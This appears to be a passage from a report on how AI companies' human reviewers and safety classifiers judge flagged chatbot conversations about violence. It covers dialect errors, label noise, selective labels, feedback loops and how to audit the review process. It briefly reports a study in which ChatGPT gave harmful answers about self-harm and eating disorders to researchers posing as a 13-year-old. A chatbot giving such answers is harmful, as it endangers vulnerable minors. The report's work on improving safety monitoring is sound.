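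The company should test for missed dangers separately. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, for 80% power, detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others have 10% takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting one with 15% takes about 800. Few companies will have 200 real dangerous cases in Kiswahili, so native speakers will have to write most of them. Reading these cases is unpleasant, so the company should count that time toward reviewers' limits on disturbing material.

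Companies that compare many languages can also mistake chance differences for real gaps. If reviewers have the same true error rate of 10% in ten languages, and the company tests 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will still differ by about nine percentage points on average. An analyst can check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the results randomly among the languages thousands of times and counting how often a gap at least that large appears.

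Invented conversations may miss whatever is currently confusing reviewers, so the company should also check real ones. Native speakers can read a random sample of dismissed and escalated cases in the original language, without seeing the first verdict. If they overturn 3% of the English verdicts and 12% of the Tamil ones, the Tamil cases need attention. The company can usually group real cases by language or country, but it should not guess users' ethnicity from their names, and can use the matched conversations to test for ethnic bias.

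Native speakers also make mistakes. In the hate speech tests, they wrongly labelled 55% of the harmless French look-alikes as hateful. A second native speaker should therefore read some of the same cases, and the company should calculate kappa for the pair before treating either one's verdict as correct.

### Which remedies are worth trying

The most obvious remedy, and probably the best, is to use reviewers who know the dialect. CDT recommends that moderators judge only content in their own dialect. A company can't employ someone for every dialect at every hour, but it can keep a list of speakers to call before it refers a case to the police. But a reviewer from a small language community may know the user, and a reviewer from a country in civil war may support one side. Reviewers need an easy way to decline a case, and someone from elsewhere should read a sample of their decisions.

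Diverse panels are more useful for writing rules and gold cases than for deciding live cases. A panel can identify in an afternoon which phrases the rubric leads reviewers to misread, and its work then helps every reviewer. On a live case, a majority vote could overrule the one person who recognises the slang. If a panel does vote, that person's explanation should count for more than the number of people who disagree.

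Context notes take little work to write. Reviewers could learn from a note on the Brazilian phrase that it often means killing someone, that people also use it in jokes and comments on the news, and that it is more worrying when it appears with a named person and a date. The note should describe the phrase and avoid claims about Brazilians. Slang changes quickly, so each note needs a date and someone responsible for updating it. Reviewers should also see the original text beside any translation, and nobody should refer a user to the police on the basis of a translation alone.

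Dialect priming is harder to recommend for threats. The evidence for it concerns offence, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of research, warns that priming can feed raters' biases instead of suppressing them. A reviewer who learns that a user is probably Black may become more careful with slang or more suspicious of the user. Explaining unfamiliar words gives the reviewer the useful information without a guess about the user's race. A company that still tries priming should test it on matched dangerous conversations as well as harmless ones, because priming could reduce false alarms just by making reviewers dismiss more cases.

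### Must one threshold apply to everyone?

Some people will object that all this is special treatment. If one user's death threat leads to a call to the police, another's should too, whatever their background.

Staff at American social media companies made a similar argument to CDT, saying that uniform rules treat users equally, are easier to apply and help resist pressure from governments. TikTok, by contrast, adapts some of its rules to each region. It allowed videos about khat, a stimulant plant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania, and its moderators admitted forgetting which rule applied where. Local rules can also silence people who challenge local norms, such as those who write about gay rights.

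The objection is right about the threshold for threats, because whether a woman in Lagos is in danger does not depend on local taste. But the threshold applies to the probability of an attack, and the same words can imply different probabilities in different places. Suppose the threshold is 2%. A reviewer who learns that "may you bury me" is an endearment corrects an estimate that was far too high, and the threshold stays at 2%. Learning what it means to cancel someone's CPF can move a case from well below the threshold to well above it.

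A single threshold will not make error rates equal across groups. If harmless people in one group often use violent slang, some of them will look riskier even to a well-informed reviewer, and the group will get more false alarms. The company could equalise the rates by raising that group's threshold, but then it would miss more of the group's real threats, and the victims would often be relatives and neighbours from the same group. Better information about the slang can reduce both kinds of error, so it is worth trying first.

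The strongest reason for different thresholds is that a false referral does more harm in some places than in others. If police violence doubles that harm, a threshold of 2% rises to about 4%. This is a reason to set the threshold by how the local police behave, and to record why. It does not justify a separate threshold for an ethnic group, even though the police may treat that group worse. A company worried about such treatment can withhold details that reveal ethnicity, unless they help to find the person.

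## How reviewer error enters classifiers and training data

A reviewer who mistakes a crime novel for a plan to commit a crime harms one novelist. If the company uses that decision as a training label for a classifier, the classifier may keep flagging other novelists for the same reason after the reviewer has left.

### Five routes from verdict to data

| Route | What happens | What wrong verdicts can do |
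|---|---|---|
| Training a detection classifier | The classifier learns from labelled conversations which ones to flag | Teach it to flag harmless conversations or ignore dangerous ones |
| Setting its threshold | Staff use past verdicts to choose the score above which the software flags a conversation | Put the threshold too high or too low for every user |
| Testing it | Staff compare its flags with stored verdicts | Make a good classifier look bad, or a bad one look good |
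| Tuning the chatbot's refusals | The chatbot learns from examples which requests to refuse | Make it refuse novelists or help attackers |
| Checking an AI judge | Staff compare the judge's verdicts with people's | Favour a judge that copies people's mistakes |

Companies confirm parts of this. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists flagged conversations among its sources of training data, so they may be used for more than its safety classifiers. The same material may be used in several stages of training, which could include teaching Claude what to refuse. Google lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as one use of people's Gemini chats.

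Neither company says that when it uses a flagged conversation, the reviewer's verdict becomes the label. The verdict probably often does, since a company has little reason to pay for a second judgement when it has already stored one, but this is an inference.

In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner, an internal AI judge, by rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts. Its older classifiers learned from thousands of examples selected by hand. OpenAI does not say whether those experts also review live cases, or whether the examples include verdicts on live cases. In its April 2026 account of violence review, it says only that it strengthens detection in response to "observed usage", new risks and expert advice.

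None of the three companies explains how it sets its thresholds. OpenAI has promised to check its thresholds for violence periodically, and reviewers' verdicts are the obvious data to check them against. Published designs use human feedback in this way. *SafeGPT* (2026), a workplace filter, uses feedback on false positives to adjust thresholds and feedback on misses to update classifiers. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats human feedback as a "high-confidence signal", which is reasonable only if someone has measured how often that feedback is wrong.

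Appeals can correct some labels, but only if the company uses their outcomes to update its training data. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that a successful appeal will reverse the enforcement action, but does not mention the stored label. A novelist who was banned by mistake could get the account back while the classifier is still trained on the wrong label. Even if the company updates the label, appeals will correct only violations that reviewers wrongly found, not those they missed, because nobody appeals when a reviewer dismisses a flag.

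### Random, one-sided and case-dependent errors

Researchers call errors in labels label noise. Its effect depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

Random noise comes from slips that could happen on any case, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 similar jokes about murdering a landlord, and reviewers mislabel 5% of them at random. The classifier gets 950 examples labelled harmless and 50 labelled dangerous, so it learns that such jokes are usually harmless. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that a model may need more data to perform equally well when labels contain random noise. Even if the model is no worse, it will score lower when researchers test it against the noisy labels.

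A team that prefers false alarms to missed cases, as Meta's reviewers of parental alerts do, will produce one-sided noise, meaning errors that mostly go in the same direction. More data cannot cancel these errors, because too few errors go the other way to balance them.

Case-dependent noise is concentrated in particular kinds of conversation. If nine in ten reviewers do not know that "stick" can mean a gun, about 900 of every 1,000 threats that depend on this word will be labeled "harmless". Collecting ten times as many examples would give the classifier about 9,000 wrong labels. The dialect errors in the previous section are of this kind.

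A little algebra shows why the differences matter. Take a group of conversations that the classifier cannot tell apart. Let *q* be the share that are truly dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous ones that reviewers miss, and *f* the share of harmless ones that they wrongly mark. The share that reviewers label dangerous is

f + (1 − m − f) × q.

If *m* and *f* are equal and the same for every group, a group of mostly dangerous conversations still gets mostly danger labels. One-sided noise preserves the order of the groups but distorts the estimated risks. With *m* at 20% and *f* at 2%, a group with no dangerous conversations would appear to have a 2% risk, which was the threshold for calling the police in the earlier example.

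Case-dependent noise can make a classifier rank a more dangerous group of conversations as safer. Suppose half the conversations in a slang group are dangerous, but reviewers miss 90% of those. If they also wrongly label 2% of safe conversations dangerous, they will label 6% of the group dangerous. In an ordinary group where 10% are dangerous and reviewers miss 20% of those, the same false-positive rate means they will label almost 10% dangerous. A classifier trained on these labels will rank the slang group as safer, though dangerous conversations are five times as common in it.

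Publicly available safety datasets seem to contain labelling errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents cases from HarmBench in which labellers overlooked a violation because the user claimed a professional role, such as journalist. It also presents cases from BeaverTails in which labellers marked harmless requests as unsafe because the subject was sensitive. The examples come from cases where the paper's own system disagreed with the labels, so they show what the errors look like but not how common they are.

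### When most danger labels are wrong

When dangerous conversations are rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can make most of the "dangerous" labels in a dataset wrong. Suppose software flags 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and reviewers miss 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly mark 2% of the rest as dangerous. They would label 278 conversations dangerous, and 198 of those labels would be wrong.

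| Invented example | Labelled dangerous | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The reviewers label 278 conversations as dangerous, and 198 of those labels (71%) are wrong. Anyone who judges the flagging software by these labels will conclude that 2.8% of its flags are dangerous, when the true figure is 1%.

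Suppose an engineer builds a perfect classifier, which marks exactly the 100 dangerous conversations. The labels confirm only 80 of these, so its measured precision is 80%. The labels mark 278 conversations as dangerous in total, so its measured recall is 29% (80 of 278). Because of these scores, the engineer would probably try to improve a classifier that makes no errors.

A worse classifier could easily score higher. If 150 of the reviewers' 198 false alarms are crime stories, another classifier might learn to flag those stories along with the 80 threats that reviewers recognised. Measured against the reviewers' labels, its precision would be 100% and its recall 83%, but about two thirds of its flags would be stories, and it would miss 20 real threats. A company that used these labels to choose between the two classifiers would deploy the worse one.

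A check on agreement may not catch the problem. For *Case as Judge* (2026), a system that moderates content by comparing it with past cases, twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of labels went through double-blind review, and the researchers accepted a batch only if agreement was above 95%. Two reviewers who had the error rates in the example and made mistakes independently would agree on 95.8% of the 10,000 conversations, so their batch would pass even though 71% of each reviewer's danger labels were wrong. The actual case library may contain many more violations than the example queue, which would make the 95% threshold harder to meet.

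### Conversations that never get a label

So far, every conversation in the example has had a human verdict. In practice, people read only the conversations that the software selects, so the rest have no human verdict. This gap is called selective labels.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, illustrate the problem with bail. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial, so nobody can check whether an algorithm that would have released them was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his own work for a small-loans company. He could easily test an AI system where it would have refused people the loan officers had approved, because he had the repayment records, but he could not test it where it would have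 lent to people they had refused.

A new detection classifier has this problem too. Suppose it flags 10,000 conversations, 8,000 of which the old classifier also flagged. Reviewers have already found 80 dangerous ones among the 8,000, and we'll assume they were right. Nobody has read the other 2,000, so the new classifier's precision could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of them are dangerous, to 20.8%, if all of them are. Reading all 2,000 would take about 200 hours, but a random sample would narrow the range much faster.

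Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. Researchers start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They can then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with the stricter judge's figure. An AI company could do something similar with reviewers, because investigators see more of the cases handled by reviewers who escalate more often. But this works only for flagged cases, since reviewers don't see the others. D'Amour describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that combines the records of two groups of decision-makers to narrow the range of estimates for an AI system's performance, though a range remains wherever nobody has observed the outcome.

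Leaving conversations unread also affects what the next classifier learns. Suppose users write 100 threats, 60 in ordinary English and 40 in a slang that the current classifier handles badly. It flags 54 of the first group and two of the second, and reviewers recognise all 56. A new classifier that finds those same 56 will score 100% recall on the labelled data, although it misses 44% of the threats. If engineers also add unflagged conversations to the training data as harmless examples, a convenient way to get millions of them, the data may include 38 slang threats labelled harmless and only two labelled dangerous. Training on that data would teach the new classifier to ignore threats in that slang.

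One correction is to give more weight to cases that had little chance of getting a label. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls this chance the propensity score. In the example, it is 90% for the English threats and 5% for the slang ones. Counting each labelled English threat as 1/0.9 cases and each labelled slang threat as 1/0.05, or 20, recovers the true numbers of 60 and 40. These chances are invented for the example, and a real company would have to read some unflagged conversations to estimate them. If the classifier had flagged none of the slang threats, weighting could not recover them, because there would be no labelled cases to weight.

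De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, also warn that standard corrections often fail, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They suggest filling in some of the missing labels with experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently agree. This could work for threats that every reviewer would recognise, but it would add errors to the training data when every reviewer misreads the same slang.

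### Feedback loops

When a company retrains its classifier on what the last one found, the gap can grow. The best-known model of this is in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). It uses an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

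If crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols settle on a split that depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the police never learn that the areas are the same. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, all the patrols eventually go to B. In a simulation of the two busiest areas, based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

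Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, because they enter the record whether or not an officer is there, but in the model they do not remove it. The researchers propose discounting what police find in places they visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to the other, police would discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second before updating the model.

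Flags are like police patrols, and confirmed threats are like the crimes that officers find. Chat companies get fewer outside reports of what their flags miss. But a classifier also learns from the flags that reviewers dismiss, whereas the urn model of policing never removes a ball when a patrol finds no crime. A classifier can also flag both kinds of conversation at once. Flagging therefore seems less likely to concentrate entirely on one kind of conversation than to leave a lasting blind spot.

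*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measured such a blind spot on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Two of the researchers independently labelled 4,000 posts, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows how Bluesky's own system did on three sets of 1,000 posts. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

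| Posts | Unsafe, according to the researchers | F1 score of Bluesky's system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts it had labelled as harmful | 83.7% | 0.91 |
| Random posts | 2.7% | 0.22 |
| Unlabelled posts most similar to the labelled ones | 34.6% | 0 |

The system's recall on posts it had labelled was necessarily 100%, so testing it only on those posts would make it look excellent. Its recall on random posts was 12%, but that sample had only about 27 unsafe posts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. The zero in the last row is also automatic, because the researchers chose posts without a label. The 34.6% is more informative, since it shows that many harmful posts were very close to ones the system had caught.

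Most of Bluesky's automatic labels concern sexual or graphic content, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for threats in private chats. The researchers also did not have the internal rules that Bluesky's human moderators follow. But an AI company could easily use the same method to search for unflagged conversations that resemble confirmed threats.

That search would still miss threats that resemble nothing on file. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail, a classifier that screens users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. The security company Sangfor retrains it on failures found in live traffic. On an unfamiliar threat, the guardrail tends to err in one direction, either blocking too much or missing too much, so the researchers give extra weight in training to the kinds of case it currently misjudges. They also look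 for conversations far from anything in the training data, because a new kind of harm in ordinary-looking language may otherwise never be included in retraining. A person examines a cluster of these conversations once it has at least 30 members. That threshold is sensible for a new type of scam, but too high to catch one person planning an attack in unusual language.

### Errors in test sets

Test sets also contain label errors, although researchers used to worry mainly about training data and often assumed that test data were correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The researchers used models to find labels that looked wrong, then showed each of these items to five online workers, who confirmed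 51% of the suspected errors on average. The estimate is a minimum because people did not check the labels that the models had accepted.

Most of the errors were systematic, and larger models reproduced them more often than smaller ones. Correcting the labels did not change which models ranked highest overall. But on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a small model would have beaten a larger one on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled test images had been 6% higher. These image models are now old, but their behaviour resembles that of the invented classifier that scored well by learning reviewers' false alarms.

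Newer studies have found the same problem in safety data. *GuardReasoner* (2025) corrected labels in five tests of whether a classifier recognises harmful chatbot answers. After the correction, the average F1 score of its own 3-billion-parameter model rose from 80.8% to 85.4%, while that of Llama Guard 3, an earlier classifier from Meta, rose from 65.0% to 66.9%. The gap between them grew from 15.8 to 18.5 points.

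*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a substantial share of a classifier's apparent mistakes came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. For example, some questions about lethal methods or covert poisoning were labelled safe. However, the researchers inspected only cases where their classifier disagreed with the label. This can only improve the classifier's score, because nobody looks at cases where the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way. A fairer check would also include a random sample of cases where they agree.

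Experts can introduce new errors when they relabel data. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that an expert correcting a well-known test for language models accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), researchers relabelled existing safety datasets in two phases and had people settle the disputes, which should catch most such errors.

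Other datasets rely much less on people. According to *GSPR* (2025), GPT-4 labelled the WildGuard dataset, and human annotators who checked 500 samples agreed with more than 90% of the labels for prompts. *Aegis2.0* (2025) used a majority vote of three language models to label chatbot responses, and selected those models by how closely their labels matched WildGuard's. GPT-4's mistakes could therefore have influenced which models labelled the Aegis2.0 dataset. A survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), warns of a similar "circular bias" when a model learns from data it generated itself.

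Detecting such drift requires human labels, but a disagreement between the labels and the model does not show which is wrong. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model classified 22.3% of 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic. It agreed with the human labels at a kappa of only 0.25 and flagged as toxic 19% of the comments that human raters had considered acceptable. Haiku may be too strict, or the raters may have been too tolerant. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the disputed comments without knowing which verdict came from the model.

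### What a majority vote removes

Companies can reduce errors by having several people label each case and storing the majority verdict. This works well when the errors are random. If three reviewers each mislabel a random 5% of cases, the majority will be wrong on only 0.7%.

Majority voting works badly when a minority of reviewers know something that the others don't. Suppose a fifth of reviewers recognise a slang threat and the rest always dismiss it. A single reviewer chosen at random will get it right 20% of the time. A majority vote of three will get it right 10% of the time, and a vote of nine only 2%, at nine times the cost of a single reviewer.

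Keeping all the votes avoids this loss. Engineers can train a classifier on the share of reviewers who saw a threat, or create a separate category for disputed cases. *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, uses such a category in its training data, labeling samples with a two-to-one vote "borderline".

However, the share of reviewers who mark a case as dangerous can differ from the probability that it is dangerous. In the 278-label example, a case read by one reviewer, who marked it as dangerous, has 100% of the votes for danger but a 29% chance of being dangerous. If no reviewer on the panel knows the slang, they will all give the same wrong label.

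### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each person is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. It needs several reviewers to have read the same cases, and works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at each case, for example by taking the share of reviewers who marked it as dangerous.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate how often each reviewer misses a dangerous case and how often each wrongly marks a harmless one. Calculate the base rate too.
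3. Use these rates to work out a new probability of danger for each case, so that a verdict from a reliable reviewer counts for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, starting from the odds that a case is dangerous before anyone reads it. Each "dangerous" verdict multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*)/*f*, and each "harmless" verdict multiplies them by *m*/(1 − *f*), where *m* is that reviewer's miss rate and *f* is their false-alarm rate. The table applies this to reviewers with the error rates in the 278-label example.

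| Verdicts on one case | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| One "dangerous" | 29% |
| Two "dangerous" | 94% |
| Two "dangerous", one "harmless" | 77% |
| One "dangerous", one "harmless" | 8% |
| One "dangerous", two "harmless" | 2% |

If the outvoted reviewer in the last row is unusually good, missing only 5% of dangerous cases and wrongly marking 0.5% of harmless ones, the probability that the case is dangerous rises from just under 2% to 7%. A simple majority vote would discard the warning either way.

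The method needs at least three reviewers who read the same cases. Two reviewers' verdicts give only three independent numbers, and the method has to estimate five. A third reviewer raises the count to seven numbers for seven unknowns. The rarity of dangerous cases is a bigger difficulty. Estimating one reviewer's miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 dangerous cases, and at a base rate of 1% a reviewer would have to read 6,000 flags to see that many. Adding past cases with known outcomes would cut the reading considerably.

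Small errors in the estimated rates can greatly change the corrected total. With the true rates of 20% and 2%, the company can work backwards from 278 danger labels to the correct total of 100 dangerous conversations. If it thought that reviewers wrongly marked 2.5% of harmless conversations as dangerous, it would estimate only 36 dangerous ones, and at 1.5% it would estimate 163.

The method also assumes that reviewers err independently and that each is equally reliable on every kind of case, but neither assumption holds for slang. If four of five reviewers dismiss the same slang threats, the calculation will tend to classify those threats as harmless, rate the fifth reviewer as prone to false alarms, and give less weight to the only person who understands the messages. A company should therefore read a reviewer's unusual verdicts before it lowers that reviewer's rating, and estimate error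 rates separately for different languages where it has enough cases.

### Relabelling suspect cases

A company can also find wrong labels and replace them instead of correcting for errors statistically. Rereading all 278 danger labels in the example would take about 28 hours and should remove most of the 198 false ones. The 20 missed threats are much harder to find, because they are scattered among 9,722 dismissed conversations. Reading all of those would take more than 970 hours.

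Northcutt and colleagues' approach can shorten the search for wrong labels. A company trains a classifier on part of the labelled data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and sends people the cases where a confident prediction differs from the existing label. This finds random slips efficiently, since a classifier has no way to predict them. It is weakest on systematic mistakes, because if a classifier has learned to treat a slang threat as harmless, its prediction will match the wrong label.

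Even people who reread cases without seeing the old label or the classifier's prediction will sometimes agree on a wrong answer. Northcutt and colleagues found a few mistaken corrections that all five workers had supported. When experts cannot settle a case, it is better to mark it as disputed than to force a label, and to exclude it when calculating a classifier's accuracy.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

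Some newer classifiers need far fewer labels. A traditional classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from examples that people labelled. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes the written policy and the conversation as input and reasons about whether the policy applies. When the policy changes, staff can edit the text instead of relabelling thousands of cases and retraining the classifier.

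A classifier given a written policy does not have to learn from reviewers' past verdicts, which removes one way for their mistakes to persist. If reviewers wrongly escalated crime fiction last year, for example, the policy can include a clear exception for fiction. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. With the full policy, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

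Past human decisions can be about as useful as written rules. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the same model examples of earlier moderation decisions instead of the policy, it scored 0.59. Using examples was slower and more expensive, and any mistakes in them would have become part of the model's instructions.

Policy-reading classifiers still depend on human labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, to match experts' judgements, so it could have learned any errors the experts shared. Safety Reasoner is also slow and expensive to run, so in areas such as self-harm OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content it should assess. If a small classifier has learned to ignore a kind of slang, the better model won't assess conversations missed as a result.

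Human labels also affect how good these models appear to be. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports internal test scores of 46.3% for the 120b model, 43.6% for the 20b model and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. A model got credit for an item only if it matched the "golden set" labels for every policy it was given. If an item had ten policies and 2% of the labels for each were wrong, about 18% of items would have at least one wrong label, and even a perfect model would fail on them. OpenAI does not publish the number of policies or the label error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the models.

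Labels may still be the better choice for complex risks, since OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *CoPE* (2025) presents another small model that reads a policy, and its developers want future versions to learn from moderators' feedback and users' appeals. That could reintroduce reviewers' mistakes.

The source of error can also shift from the labels to the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. If a rubric requires a named target, a human reviewer may still escalate a frightening message about "her", but a classifier that follows the rubric closely will fail to flag every such message, in every language, until somebody rewrites the rule.

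A company that switches to policy-reading classifiers can therefore buy fewer labels, but it should spend more on each one. Suppose it chooses between two versions of a policy using a test set with 50 dangerous conversations. One wrong label would hardly matter among 50,000 training labels, but among these 50 it changes the measured recall by two percentage points, which could be enough to select the wrong version.

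## Auditing a review operation

An auditor checks whether a review operation works as well as its managers think. The auditor can be an outside firm or an employee from another department, but should not report to the person who runs the review. Most checks use records the company already has. Reading conversations that the software never flagged is the expensive one.

### Testing the reviewers

The quickest way to measure how many dangerous conversations reviewers miss is to hide gold cases in the normal queue. If each of the 200 reviewers in the invented example gets one dangerous gold case a day, the auditor has 1,000 results after five days, enough to estimate the team's miss rate to within about two percentage points.

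The same test is a poor way to judge one person. Over 20 shifts, a reviewer who misses 10% of dangerous cases will miss two on average, and one who misses 20% will miss four. About one time in four, the worse reviewer will match or beat the better one by luck.

Gold cases also have to look real, because reviewers will read a case more carefully if they recognise it or notice that the account has no history. Because experts had to agree on the answers, gold cases tend to be easier than the cases that cause trouble.

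Blind second readings use live cases, so reviewers cannot tell they are being tested. They reveal disagreements but not mistakes that both readers make. Auditors can use tests with matched cases to find those.

Rereading randomly chosen dismissals is an inefficient way to find missed threats. In the hypothetical queue, the first reviewers dismiss about 9,500 flags a day, of which nine are dangerous. A second reader who checked 1,000 of them at random would come across about one. It would be better to include more dismissals where the classifier's score was high or the first reviewer was unsure.

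### Hours, turnover and sick leave

Review software can log how long each conversation was open. Reading 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes, so a reviewer who dismissed a conversation of that length after 90 seconds almost certainly did not read it all. The auditor should also ask for the age of the oldest unread flag and the number of flags that somebody closed without opening. The team described by the Pulitzer Center could not keep up with its messages, and a company with that problem can easily hide it by reporting average reading time, which leaves out unread flags.

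High turnover or sick leave on one team can be an early sign that the work is making people ill. But freelancers who aren't paid when sick will record little sick leave, and people also resign for better pay elsewhere. Comparing teams that have the same contract but read different material removes some of this ambiguity, and confidential interviews with former reviewers would remove more.

A vendor may hold all these records, so the AI company needs a contract that gives it the right to inspect them. On a team of six, a monthly figure for sick leave can reveal who was ill, so the auditor should combine figures from small teams or use longer periods.

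### Appeals and complaints

Successful appeals show that a company punished some people by mistake. The table uses Anthropic (2025) for the first period, Anthropic (2026) for the second, and the July edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026) for the third.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
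| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled as the number of bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more generous towards people who appealed. An auditor could find out by having the same readers judge a sample of appeals from both periods.

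Most banned users never appeal. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts in six months, but if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The real number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Checking 400 randomly chosen unappealed bans would give their error rate to within about three percentage points.

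An auditor can also submit complaints and check the responses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did this in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They then reported harmful answers through OpenAI's form for European users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one report got a response.

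Somebody at OpenAI may have read the other 19 reports without replying, and an auditor with access to internal records could check this. The reports were about the chatbot's answers, so the result does not show how OpenAI handles a warning about a dangerous user.

### What the police found

In *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little more than two a day. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC's child abuse tip line in the first half of the year, or about 700 a day. The gap is partly because American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find.

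OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases, one in Brazil and one in Florida. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or whether the total was higher than in earlier quarters. Because the company chose the two cases, they are weak evidence about the other 200 or so.

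To learn more, a company has to ask the police. Three months after each referral, it could use a short form to ask whether officers found a weapon or other evidence of a plan, and whether anyone got hurt when they visited. Many forces will not reply. Suppose a company gets replies about 60 of 200 referrals, and 45 of them describe a real danger. The share of all 200 referrals that involved a real danger could be anywhere from about 23% to 93%, depending on the 140 cases with no reply. A company should therefore publish the number of replies along with any such results.

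Some cases would remain uncertain even if every police force replied. If officers take a man's gun and no attack follows, nobody can know whether he would have used it. The Brazilian farmer left custody with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son, but his lawyer still denies his guilt. An auditor should count such a case as unresolved rather than as a success.

News of attacks can also help the company find dangerous users it missed. After a serious attack, staff can search for the attacker's accounts and check whether the classifier flagged them and who read the flags. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account after her name became public. A company that did this after every attack it heard about would gradually build a set of dangerous users that did not depend on what its classifier had flagged.

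### Conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewers judge only flagged conversations (the selective labels problem), so the auditor also has to read some unflagged ones. Dangerous conversations are so rare, however, that even a large random sample may contain none.

Suppose the auditor reads 30,000 random unflagged conversations and finds nothing dangerous. If a share *p* of all unflagged conversations were dangerous, the chance of finding none among *n* would be

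(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Reading 30,000 conversations at six minutes each would take 3,000 hours, and if none were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million conversations would include 1,000 missed cases, a hundred times as many as the classifier misses in the invented example. To lower the limit to ten missed cases, the auditor would have to read about 3 million conversations without finding a dangerous one.

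A better sample includes more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold for flagging. If the classifier works reasonably well, dangerous conversations are more common there than among those with very low scores. The auditor can also estimate how many more dangerous conversations the company would catch by lowering the threshold.

Suppose the classifier misses 100 dangerous conversations in 10 million, and 60 of these are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. The auditor, who does not know this, reads 20,000 conversations from that group and 10,000 from the rest.

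| Invented example | Conversations | Dangerous | Read by the auditor | Dangerous ones found, on average | Each one found represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 60 | 20,000 | 12 | 5 |
| All other unflagged conversations | 9.9 million | 40 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 990 |

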